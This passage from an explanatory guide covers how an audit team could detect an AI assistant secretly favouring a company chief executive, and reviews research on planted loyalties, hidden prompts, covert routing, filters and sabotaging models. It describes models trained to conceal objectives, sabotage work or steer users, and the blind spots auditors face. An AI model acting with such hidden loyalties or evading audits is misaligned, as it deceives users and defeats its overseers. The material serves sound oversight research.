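These notes protected a company and did not mention an executive, but the same arrangement could protect Dreyer. The Holmgate team would miss it if they checked only the system prompt. For every document in a captured request, they should compare the text the model received with the page a person sees. Anything that appears only in the model's version needs an explanation. They can then search the whole document store for Dreyer's name and for phrases such as "do not mention".

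The team should read every hidden block it finds, even if there are a hundred and the first few dozen are dull. Someone who checked ten of WhatsApp's 102 blocks at random would have had about an 81% chance of missing both troubling ones.

Where a document came from also matters. If Holmgate's assistant searches the web, it may pick up an instruction that an outsider planted on a page, perhaps an admirer of Dreyer or a public relations firm. The assistant would then give answers that serve Dreyer without anyone at Holmgate having done anything. But if the instruction is in Holmgate's own help pages, someone with permission to edit them must have put it there, and those pages should have their own change history.

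### Which sources reach the model

A search can favour Dreyer at several points. In a typical system, software turns the user's question into a search query and looks for matches in an index of searchable documents. It ranks the matches, keeps the top few because the model can process only a limited amount of text, and passes on selected passages. A report criticising Dreyer may be missing from the index, excluded by a rule, or ranked too low. The software may also pass on a passage that leaves out the damaging paragraph. In all these cases, the captured text would look normal because the criticism would be absent from it.

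The team therefore needs the search log as well, with the query, the full list of matches, their ranks and the passages that the software selected. It can then work backwards from a document that ought to have appeared. For the missing fine, this would be the regulator's public notice:

1. Is the notice in the index at all? If not, did someone remove it, or did the software never collect it?
2. Does the employee's original query find it, and at what rank?
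3. Did a rule about preferred or blocked sources move it down the list or take it out?
4. Did the passage about the fine reach the model?

If the passage reached the model and the answer still left it out, the search was not the cause. This could have happened with the February instruction to Grok to ignore certain sources, since the search may still have returned them. A model may also search for slanted sources without any instruction, as Grok 4 did when it consulted Musk's views.

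If the team doesn't know which document is missing, it can ask the same question about Dreyer and several rival executives, then count how many of the retrieved sources are independent and how many are critical. A difference wouldn't prove interference, because Holmgate's website has more pages about Dreyer than about anyone else, many companies deliberately prioritize their own documents in customer support, and Dreyer may have attracted less criticism than the rivals. But if the search ranks Holmgate's press releases above news reports while treating other companies' press releases as less reliable than news reports, someone should be able to explain why.

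The team should review rules about sources the same way it reviews prompts. It should ask for the lists of blocked and preferred websites, any setting that raises or lowers a source's rank, and the history of changes to each. These settings may be numbers in a configuration file, which a reviewer looking for suspicious sentences could easily miss.

A simpler check for the staff survey summary is to find out whether the complaints about Dreyer were in the text the internal assistant received. If the survey was too long, the software may have cut off the last pages, which may have contained the complaints. Running the summary again with the answers in a different order would test this.

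### Whether users notice a slanted prompt

A randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 suggests that Holmgate's managers should not count on any of its users noticing a slant and complaining, even though it has many.

For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what causes what. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data on a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

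The analysts faced four decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) reproduces the list in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The analysts had to decide whether to measure crops per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two standard methods to use to compare farms, whether to cover all the cooperative's members or only those enrolled in the programme, and whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more. The final recommendation was a fifth decision.

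*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an experiment in which a coin flip determined which side an agent would take on each decision, separately for each participant. The agent received its side in a hidden system prompt, which also told it to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The participants didn't know that the agent had an assigned side.

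On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the agent disagreed with a position they had already taken, they switched 60% of the time.

Their accounts of the work gave little sign of this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Cornelißen, none of them suspected that somebody had set the agent's position in advance.

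The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). If the agent's side had made no difference, a gap at least this large would have appeared about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The estimate is rough because it rests on one recommendation from each of 50 people, so it does not show that the agent had no effect.

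The researchers could also predict 82% of the recommendations from the sides assigned on the four earlier decisions alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% figure. If the result is confirmed, an instruction could influence a report on Dreyer without mentioning Dreyer, by affecting small choices such as which incidents count as safety failures or which years to include.

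The Holmgate team mainly concludes from the trial that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a prompt has no hidden instructions, and that even skilled users may give unreliable accounts afterwards.

This finding carries over only partly. The agent argued honestly for reasonable options, so participants had no falsehood or glaring omission to catch. An assistant that leaves out a regulator's fine is more likely to be caught, at least by users who know about the fine. People may also be more suspicious when a company's chatbot praises its chief executive than when it recommends a statistical method. The participants knew the methods but not the subject, all worked on the same artificial data, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. Nobody had asked the participants to look for a slant,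 whereas an evaluator who already suspects one will read the answers differently.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment, which appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues asked 233 people to rate their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. The participants then consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again. Some of the advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option.

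Those advisers raised the odds that people would prefer the worse option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A company that compared thousands of ratings from before and after a prompt change might detect the difference, but a single satisfied user is very little evidence either way. The participants were also ordinary members of the public making decisions about shopping and personal problems, so their reactions may not predict how a journalist would respond to a flattering account of Dreyer.

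Neither experiment removes the need to test whether the model obeyed a particular instruction, and that test should check an answer's conclusions separately from its facts. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to search among defensible analyses for the result that best fitted a hypothesis, and ran each agent 20 times. The statistical estimates barely moved for either agent, but one agent reversed its written verdict on the hypothesis. If the Holmgate team finds an instruction that favours Dreyer, it should therefore check how the assistant sums up Dreyer's record, even where every date and figure is correct.

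## Checking model routing and output filters

An answer can be slanted even when the text captured from the request looks normal. The request may have gone to a different model than the team expected, or a filter may have changed the reply afterwards. For each suspicious answer, the Holmgate team needs to know which model wrote it and whether it was changed before the user received it.

### How a router chooses

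Some routing does not depend on what the user asked. A company runs copies of the same model on many servers, and software called a load balancer sends each request to a server with room for it. Other routing depends on how difficult the request is. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its router chose among several variants for every job, with the stronger variants being more expensive, as Fortune (2025) reported. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. The router also had a fault at launch that made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quoted in Information Age.

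A router can also send a request to a more cautious model if a classifier places it in a sensitive category. Sometimes the account matters too. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme places fewer restrictions on verified security professionals than on other customers, and OpenAI says openly that the level of access affects what its models write. Companies may also route by region, to obey local law or to use a nearby data centre.

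A load rule would be of little use to Dreyer, because it routes questions about Holmgate's chief executive like any others. A risk rule would be much more useful. If Holmgate already sends medical and legal questions to a cautious model, somebody could add a category called "executive reputation" and send those questions to a model that gives less critical answers about Dreyer. An account rule could send that model every question from a list of journalists, regulators or board members.

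Users might notice that answers about Dreyer arrive more slowly, or that the assistant's style changes halfway through a conversation. If the second model is a lightly retrained copy of the first, there may be no such clue. There is more evidence inside the company, because the routing rule and the second model must be stored somewhere, and the second model needs servers and a budget. If the rule instead sends requests to the same weights with a different system prompt, no extra servers are needed, and the rule and the prompt may be the only evidence.

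### Anthropic's misrouted requests

A 2025 accident at Anthropic gives some idea of how long a routing change can go unnoticed. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a fault that began on 5 August sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of the service that could read much longer texts. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

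The share of users affected was higher than these percentages. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. As a result, some users had repeated problems while others saw nothing wrong.

The first complaints came in early August and looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Anthropic began to investigate in late August and corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. It finished installing the correction everywhere on 18 September.

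Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations did not show the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which Willison highlighted as unusual. Two other bugs began in late August and produced different symptoms, including Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had not immediately connected a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change.

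Anthropic was trying to find this fault, and *Model output quality* (2025), its public notice of the incident, thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. At Holmgate, a person who had set up a diversion would not want it found. Users would also have less to report, because a fluent answer about Dreyer with some of the criticism missing is harder to notice than the worse code a programmer gets from a misrouted request.

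Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. That should catch a general decline sooner, but it would catch favouritism only if the evaluations included questions about the company's leaders.

A change in settings can also change behaviour, even when the model stays the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated product changes in March and April 2026. Each affected a different part of the traffic, and none changed the weights. One lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. Anthropic had explained that change in a message inside the product, but users still reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The Holmgate team should therefore record each request's settings as well as the model's name.

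### Rerouting that OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI has deliberately rerouted requests and said so, although users often found out some other way first. On 2 September 2025, it announced that it would route conversations showing acute distress to different models. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by lex-au, reports that on 27 September telemetry (technical data an app exchanges with the company's servers) revealed that ChatGPT was sending some prompts to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented.

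Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a wider category than acute distress. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Turley said that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that a user who didn't ask would have had little reason to notice the switch. OpenAI later put a note beginning "Used GPT-5" under some rerouted replies, which a thread in its user forum quotes (*Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, 2025).

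Something similar happened with suspected misuse. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), which announced a coding model on 5 February, stated in one sentence that requests with a high cyber risk might go automatically to the older GPT-5.2. A week later, a user who had apparently not seen that sentence posted *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) on Hacker News. The model had become much slower and felt different in the afternoon than in the morning, so the user turned on the program's logs and found "gpt-5.2" in the model name field. By the end of April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described a notice inside the product as well as the log entry.

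Both discoveries depended on a model name supplied by OpenAI's own software. OpenAI had announced the practice, so it had no reason to falsify the name. Somebody at Holmgate who wanted to hide a diversion could make the software return the first model's name when the second had answered. A mismatch in the name is therefore strong evidence of rerouting, but a match is much weaker evidence that none took place. Inside Holmgate, the team should compare the name with the server records, which ought to identify the checkpoint each server had loaded.

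OpenAI has kept changing its practice. For its GPT-5.6 models, it describes an extra safety check that delays the answer and may offer the user a faster, less capable model. The user can decline, and OpenAI says it will not silently switch models through this control. An auditor could ask Holmgate to make the same promise publicly, because a single silently diverted request would then show that Holmgate had broken it.

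### Testing whether the named model is answering

Statistical tests can help an auditor who does not trust the label. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one model will give different answers to the same question, and a single answer is weak evidence of which model produced it. The auditor collects many answers from both the service and a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts. If the service is running the same model, its answers should differ from the trusted copy's about as much as the trusted copy's differ from one another.

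Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a test that needs only text. It lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. The average of these counts, S, measures how similar two sets of answers are. The test then calculates

D = S(trusted, trusted) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(trusted, service).

If two answers match at 20 positions on average, whether they come from the same set or from different sets, D is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If answers from different sets match at only 14 positions, D is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12, which suggests two different models. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor pools the two sets, splits them at random many times and counts how often D is 12 or more.

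With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Power is the chance of detecting a real change. Most of the changes in this experiment either compressed the model, which makes it cheaper to run, or added a hidden statistical watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then tried the test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

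In a smaller experiment that matters more for Holmgate, they fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and tested it by having it continue Wikipedia passages. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. So a copy of Holmgate's model that somebody had retrained to favour Dreyer might give different answers even to questions unrelated to Dreyer.

But in that experiment every answer came from the altered model. If a router diverts only some requests, the answers from the unaltered model dilute the difference. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case with a test that measures how surprising each answer is, given the probabilities the claimed model assigns to each word. The test then makes one adjustment for the whole batch, because an honest company may use unusual settings that make all its answers somewhat more or less surprising. Finally, it counts the answers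 that are still extremely surprising and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest company's settings would produce.

The researchers tried the test on 26 services that appeared honest, and its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They also simulated services that diverted 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the test detected the diversion at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected the diversion in the two settings with short answers.

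The three poor results all involved the previous release of the same model at the same size. In one of them, the test caught no cases when the service diverted 10% of the traffic, even with 400 requests, and only 7% of cases when it diverted a quarter. A copy of the current model with some extra fine-tuning would probably resemble the original even more closely than the previous release does. An insider who wanted to serve Dreyer would have good reason to use such a copy, whereas a company trying to save money would pick a smaller model.

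Other recent tests are good at detecting substitutions made to save money. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time and a small change in the same model's randomness setting only 8% of the time. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions across 16 services and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. However, a retrained copy of Holmgate's assistant would have almost exactly the same knowledge as the original, so this method may not detect it as reliably.

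The Holmgate team can improve its chances by testing with questions about Dreyer. A rule that diverts such questions may affect only one request in a thousand across the whole service, but it would affect every request in the team's sample, and these tests detect a complete replacement far better than a rare one. The team should then repeat the test with matching questions about other executives. The trusted copy must have the same system prompt, retrieved documents and settings as the live service, or the test will pick up those differences instead.

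An outsider has no trusted copy of a closed model to compare against. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's current answers with its earlier ones, which can reveal a change but not whether the first version was sound. An outsider can also compare the answers that two accounts receive.

Employees can run a stricter check if they know a request's settings and its seed, the starting number a computer uses to produce its random choices. They can then replay the request on the trusted copy and expect almost the same words. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this is stronger than comparing samples because many different processes can produce text with the same overall statistics, while a known seed leaves very little freedom in the choice of the next word.

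### How many requests an auditor needs

Suppose a router diverts a share p of all requests at random. The chance that one request escapes is 1 − p, and the chance that n requests all escape is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one diversion, the auditor needs this number to fall to 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p when p is small.

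For a diversion of 0.1%, n is 2,995. The table applies the formula to the shares Anthropic reported, as if the misrouting had been random.

| Share of requests diverted | Where the figure comes from | Requests for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Anthropic's own service, worst hour | 18 |
| 0.8% | Anthropic's own service, early August | 373 |
| 0.18% | Amazon's cloud service, peak | 1,663 |
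| 0.1% | The example above | 2,995 |
| 0.0004% | Google's cloud service, upper limit | about 749,000 |

All the real figures concern the same model and the same fault. An auditor who reached Claude through Google's cloud would almost certainly have found nothing, so the Holmgate team should test every route customers use to reach the assistant.

The evaluator may also receive a diverted answer without recognising it. If she recognises only one in five, she needs about 15,000 requests for the same 95% chance of finding one. Even if she would recognise every diverted answer, finding none in 3,000 requests makes her only fairly confident that the share is below 0.1%, and it may not be zero. If the share were 0.05%, she would have about a 22% chance of finding none in 3,000 requests, yet a service that answers a million questions a day would be giving 500 diverted answers a day.

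The formula also assumes that each request has its own independent chance of diversion. Sticky routing breaks that assumption, because 3,000 messages in one long conversation may all go to the same server. If a router diverts all requests from a random 0.1% of accounts, the auditor needs about 3,000 accounts.

The calculation isn't useful if the diversion depends on who is asking. Suppose a rule applies only to 400 accounts that belong to reporters and regulators. An evaluator whose account is not on the list will never get a diverted answer, however many requests she sends. Staff may also have a different version of the product.

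### Reading the routing rules

The team has to read the actual rules the live router is using. The team should also ask for every model and prompt the router can reach, the conditions for each one and the history of changes. Any condition that mentions a person, a list of accounts or a region needs an owner who can explain it. Lists need particular care, because a rule may have passed review while its list was empty, and somebody may be able to add accounts without another review.

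The team learns little from reading some rules. If a rule sends a request to a second model whenever a "sensitivity score" goes above 0.8, the routing depends on how a classifier scores the request. The team can give that classifier pairs of questions that differ only in the executive's name and compare the scores. It can also ask an engineer to run the router without sending anything to a model, and see where the same question would go if it came from a newspaper's account, a regulator's account or a new customer's. Neither test requires access to private conversations.

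The next step is to compare the rules with what the router did. Holmgate's logs should show how many requests each model answered each day. If the logs are complete, the team can count every diversion instead of sampling. A model that appears in the counts but not in the rules is a serious finding, as is a model in the rules that nobody has audited.

Testing can change which model answers. Vaughan reports that after repeated flags, OpenAI's safeguards could send all of an account's requests, even harmless ones, to the less capable model. OpenAI's later checks can also temporarily apply to every request from an account. If Holmgate's router works like this, asking fifty hostile questions about Dreyer may cause it to switch an evaluator to a more cautious model. She should spread the questions over fresh accounts and mix them in random order with questions about other executives.

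### What an output filter can do

An output filter can block, replace or flag a reply, or hand the request to another model. OpenAI's products provide examples of most of these. When its coding agent blocks an answer, the user sees a notice that the content can't be shown. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error message that developers can receive when part of the answer is already on the screen. After repeated signs of suspicious activity, a user or a whole organisation can temporarily lose access to the model. The rerouting from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 is an example of handing requests to another model.

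These measures leave something for the user to see, such as an error code or a notice, but a filter can also replace an answer without any visible sign. It could have the model write a second, gentler draft and send only that one, so the user would not know about the first. Flagging can be invisible too. If Holmgate's filter flagged conversations critical of Dreyer and sent them to Dreyer's office, the answers would be unchanged, so no test of the answers could reveal the flagging. The team should therefore ask who receives the flags.

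A filter that protected Dreyer would probably look ordinary to people inside Holmgate, because the company has good reasons to block harassment and false accusations against real people. Someone could lower the threshold for text that mentions Dreyer, or label criticism of Dreyer as harassment in the examples used to train the classifier. The list of categories would still look normal after that relabeling. Researchers showed in 2026 that someone with access to a safety classifier's training can compromise the classifier with so little effect on its general performance that ordinary testing may miss the change.

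### Measuring what a filter removes

Suppression is harder to notice than promotion because users don't see what was left out. When an assistant praises Dreyer in an answer about gardening, the user can share a screenshot. When a filter removes a paragraph about a fine, the user can notice only if they already know about the fine and suspect that the model had mentioned it. A refusal is easier to see but has many innocent explanations. Each user sees only one or two refusals, so the pattern appears only when somebody counts them across users.

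The most useful measure is the block rate, the share of replies that the filter stops, for each topic and each named person. Published figures by named person seem to be lacking, so Holmgate's team will have to make its own comparison, using executives of other AI companies who face a similar amount of public criticism as controls. The team writes a set of questions and puts each person's name into them in turn. It should also count replies that are replaced or handed over, since a filter can soften many replies without blocking any.

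The sample has to be large enough to distinguish bias from chance. Suppose the filter blocks 6 of 100 replies about Dreyer and 2 of 100 about a rival. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. At 60 of 1,000 and 20 of 1,000, the percentages are the same, but chance alone would almost never produce such a gap.

The test should also include questions that invite praise. If the filter blocks criticism of Dreyer more often than criticism of the rivals, but blocks praise of each of them equally often, it is protecting Dreyer's reputation. If it blocks praise and criticism of Dreyer equally often, the cause is more likely a rule about the name, perhaps one meant to stop people impersonating the chief executive.

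These counts cover the whole service, so a high refusal rate may come from the model rather than the filter. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, has censorship in more than one layer. To test the filter alone, the team can give it prewritten paragraphs directly, changing only the name. The team should record the classifier's scores as well as its decisions. Suppose the filter blocks text that scores above 0.8, and the same criticism scores 0.7 when it is about Dreyer and 0.4 about anyone else. The filter would let both paragraphs through today, but lowering the threshold to 0.6 would block only the one about Dreyer.

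The filter's records can help date a change. If blocks for harassment doubled in the week after the regulator fined Holmgate, the team should look at what the filter stopped that week, starting with requests from staff accounts. A wave of real abuse against Dreyer could cause the same increase, but a reviewer who reads a few dozen of the blocked replies should be able to tell abuse from an accurate account of the fine.

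## Checking the weights

An auditor with a copy of a checkpoint can run tests that a live service would not allow. She can load it on an isolated machine, where no router diverts her questions and no filter changes the replies. She can ask one question ten thousand times, write the opening words of an answer herself and let the model continue, or record the activity inside the network. Nobody can quietly edit her copy during the tests, as somebody could edit a system prompt.

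But she can't read the weights as she could a prompt. Reading a prompt reveals even the instructions for questions nobody has thought to ask, while tests of the weights cover only the situations somebody tried. If the assistant protected Dreyer in one conversation out of a million, testing would take about three million conversations under the 3 / p rule from the routing tests. If it protected him only when a regulator asked about the fine, random questions might never reveal it.

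### Auditing models with a planted loyalty

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger measured how much black-box tests miss, using models in which they had planted a loyalty to one politician. The models were versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The models showed this loyalty only when a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician. They then encouraged the user, even towards violence.

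In new conversations that met these conditions, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time, so an auditor who recreated the conditions would probably have seen it within a few attempts. When an extreme user supported a different politician, the models showed it at most once in 100 conversations.

The audits started from five levels of knowledge. At each level, the researchers asked the model outright about its loyalties, supplied the opening of its answer, and supplied the opening of its private notes. They also had it continue a text outside the chat format and let it write the user's messages as well as its own. These five techniques produced 30 responses each, or 150 per model and level. The table gives the share of responses that revealed the loyalty. The last column covers the same three models before anyone planted anything in them.

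| What the auditors knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | Untouched models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. Level 2, plus the conditions that activate this one | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. Level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 5. All of the above | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

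Auditors who knew only the politician's name detected the loyalty a few times, but those who knew what kind of user triggers it found nothing. This is mildly good news for the Holmgate team because it already suspects Dreyer.

The low rates at level 4 count individual responses, not whole audits. Five of the 7B model's 150 responses revealed the loyalty, all in answer to direct questions, so an auditor who read every response would have seen five confessions. She would have struggled to tell whether they were true, because models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden goals. Although the AI judge that first scored the responses was told exactly which loyalty to look for, about a third of those it flagged were false alarms when the researchers checked them by hand.

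The table reports zeros for the untouched models after that check, which counted a response only if it matched the person, condition and behaviour in the planted loyalty. A real auditor has no such description to compare with, so she would have to spend time on vague false confessions that the table leaves out.

The false alarms were much worse in longer conversations. The researchers also used Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing agent, which held 20 conversations with each model at each level. At the first four levels, its scores barely separated the loyal models from the untouched ones. At level 5, people who read the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the loyal 1.5B and 32B models and 50% with the loyal 7B model. But the untouched 1.5B model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, probably because it was a weak model going along with an extreme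 user. Anyone who tested only the suspect model could have taken the same behaviour as proof of a hidden loyalty.

Changing the name helps here, as it does with filters. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 questions to the 7B model with four other politicians in place of the original one. The model gave loyal responses 18% of the time for the original politician and 4% to 8% of the time for the others. With 50 responses per name, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is a useful indication but not proof. At level 4, swapping the names in Petri's conversations made no meaningful difference.

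A thorough search would test every possible beneficiary under every possible condition, so the number of conversations rises quickly. With 10 people, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor needs 10,000 conversations. A team that suspects one person needs 1,000, or 5,000 if it adds four rivals as controls.

It's hard to say how far these results apply to a frontier model. The largest model tested had 32 billion weights, and a more capable one might conceal a loyalty better or might reveal it in more situations. The samples were also small, and finding nothing in 30 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. The planted loyalty was also much narrower than the favouritism Holmgate staff have seen, which appears when an employee asks for an ordinary comparison of executives. Staff don't need a sophisticated audit to detect that favouritism, though they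 may still need one to explain it.

### Looking for a loyalty in the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success checking the training data than the finished models. They took 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to rate how concerning each was on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for three sets made up mostly of ordinary conversations.

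| Share of the set that carried the loyalty | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, ones that carried the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

They argue that a single correctly flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. A company that keeps its training data can run this check with little effort. The black-box techniques did poorly on the models trained on the same three sets. With the politician's name, no technique revealed the loyalty in more than 3.3% of responses.

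The check would be harder at full scale. In each sample, the monitor also gave a 5 to two ordinary conversations. If about 2% of a million ordinary conversations set off false alarms, people would have 20,000 conversations to read. The planted conversations were also easy to spot because they encouraged violence. A training example in which an assistant politely compares several executives and leaves out Dreyer's fine would probably get a 1.

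The Holmgate team should therefore look for signs of loyalty to Dreyer specifically, not just for concerning conversations. It can pull out every example that mentions Dreyer, Holmgate or the regulator, and compare how the answers treat Dreyer with how they treat rivals. It should also check who added the examples and when. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated data might escape monitoring, so finding nothing would make a planted loyalty less likely but wouldn't rule it out. However, the loyalty they trained took dozens of times as many examples as a simple trigger phrase did, which fits Kwon's expectation about flexible loyalties.

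### Auditing games

Researchers can also test auditors with an auditing game, in which one group prepares a model with a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with four teams in 2025. Their model had a hidden aim of exploiting weaknesses in the system that scored its answers, and they had trained it not to reveal this.

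Three of the four teams found the aim. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data. People often cite the game as evidence for white-box auditing, and it does support giving auditors more access. But these teams may have learned most of what they needed from the data, so we can't tell from the result how much the weights contributed.

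Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit in January 2026 (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). The team trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, and mixed them with two harmless versions. Petri ran about 2,100 conversations with the models, and Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results.

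Bowman identified all five correctly and put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company above 97%. Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intentions, but lost that evidence when it averaged its scores and summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The same could easily happen at Holmgate, where an average "favouritism score" over thousands of questions might look normal even if a dozen answers about the fine do not, so somebody has to read the answers with the worst scores.

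Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, which they call the main limit of their result. The harmless versions complicated the game by misbehaving more than Anthropic's released models do. Bowman gave each harmless version a chance of under 50% of being a saboteur, but did not clear them completely. In a real audit, those doubts would have led to further tests.

### How much white-box tools add

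Some evidence suggests that looking inside a model helps. Lamerton and Roger used no white-box methods, but they point to earlier work at Anthropic in which simple probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) detected models with a hidden trigger. They hoped such methods would succeed where theirs had failed, but the largest recent comparison gives only limited support for this.

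For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it had learned not to admit. One is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. Another is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. An AI investigator, also based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous criterion. The team repeated this 16 times for every model and every tool.

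With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box ones in which a second AI wrote many varied prompts and collected the replies, raising success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but lowered it by three to four points on the models with the strongest training against confession. One white-box tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

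Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. The investigator reliably found flattery and self-promotion through ordinary chat, because the models showed them in everyday answers. Ordinary chat rarely revealed the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers, and none of the white-box tools helped. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation did work. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to test how it treated people from different companies. This method succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. If Holmgate's assistant has learned to answer journalists differently, the team could use the same method and see what kinds of user it invents.

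On another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, chat succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, raised this to 8, but the best black-box tools reached 15.

Part of the problem was that the investigator used its evidence poorly. In one case, a white-box tool turned up concepts closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator kept asking generic questions. A patient human specialist, or a stronger AI than Haiku 4.5, might get more from the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that their models learned a single behaviour through narrow training, which may make them easier to audit than a model whose faults developed more gradually. On this evidence, the Holmgate team should begin with many varied questions and treat what it sees inside the model as a source of ideas to test.

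### Comparing a suspect checkpoint with a trusted one

White-box methods look stronger when the auditor has something to compare. Suppose that Holmgate's staff noticed the favouritism in April and the company still has a checkpoint from January. The comparison could go like this:

1. **Check that the files differ.** A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. If the two hashes match, the weights are identical and nobody has changed them since January.
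2. **List the training that took place in between.** Holmgate may have spent February teaching the assistant mathematics. The team needs to know which changes to expect.
3. **Subtract one set of weights from the other.** The result shows which parts of the network changed and by how much, but not what the change does. If the records mention no training at all, any difference is a serious finding.
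4. **Put the same questions to both.** The team uses identical settings, leaves out Holmgate's system prompt, and asks about Dreyer and several rivals. If only the April checkpoint favours Dreyer, the cause probably lies in the training between the two.
5. **Compare the internal activity.** Both models read the same text, preferably on a subject that has nothing to do with Dreyer, and the team looks for a consistent difference.
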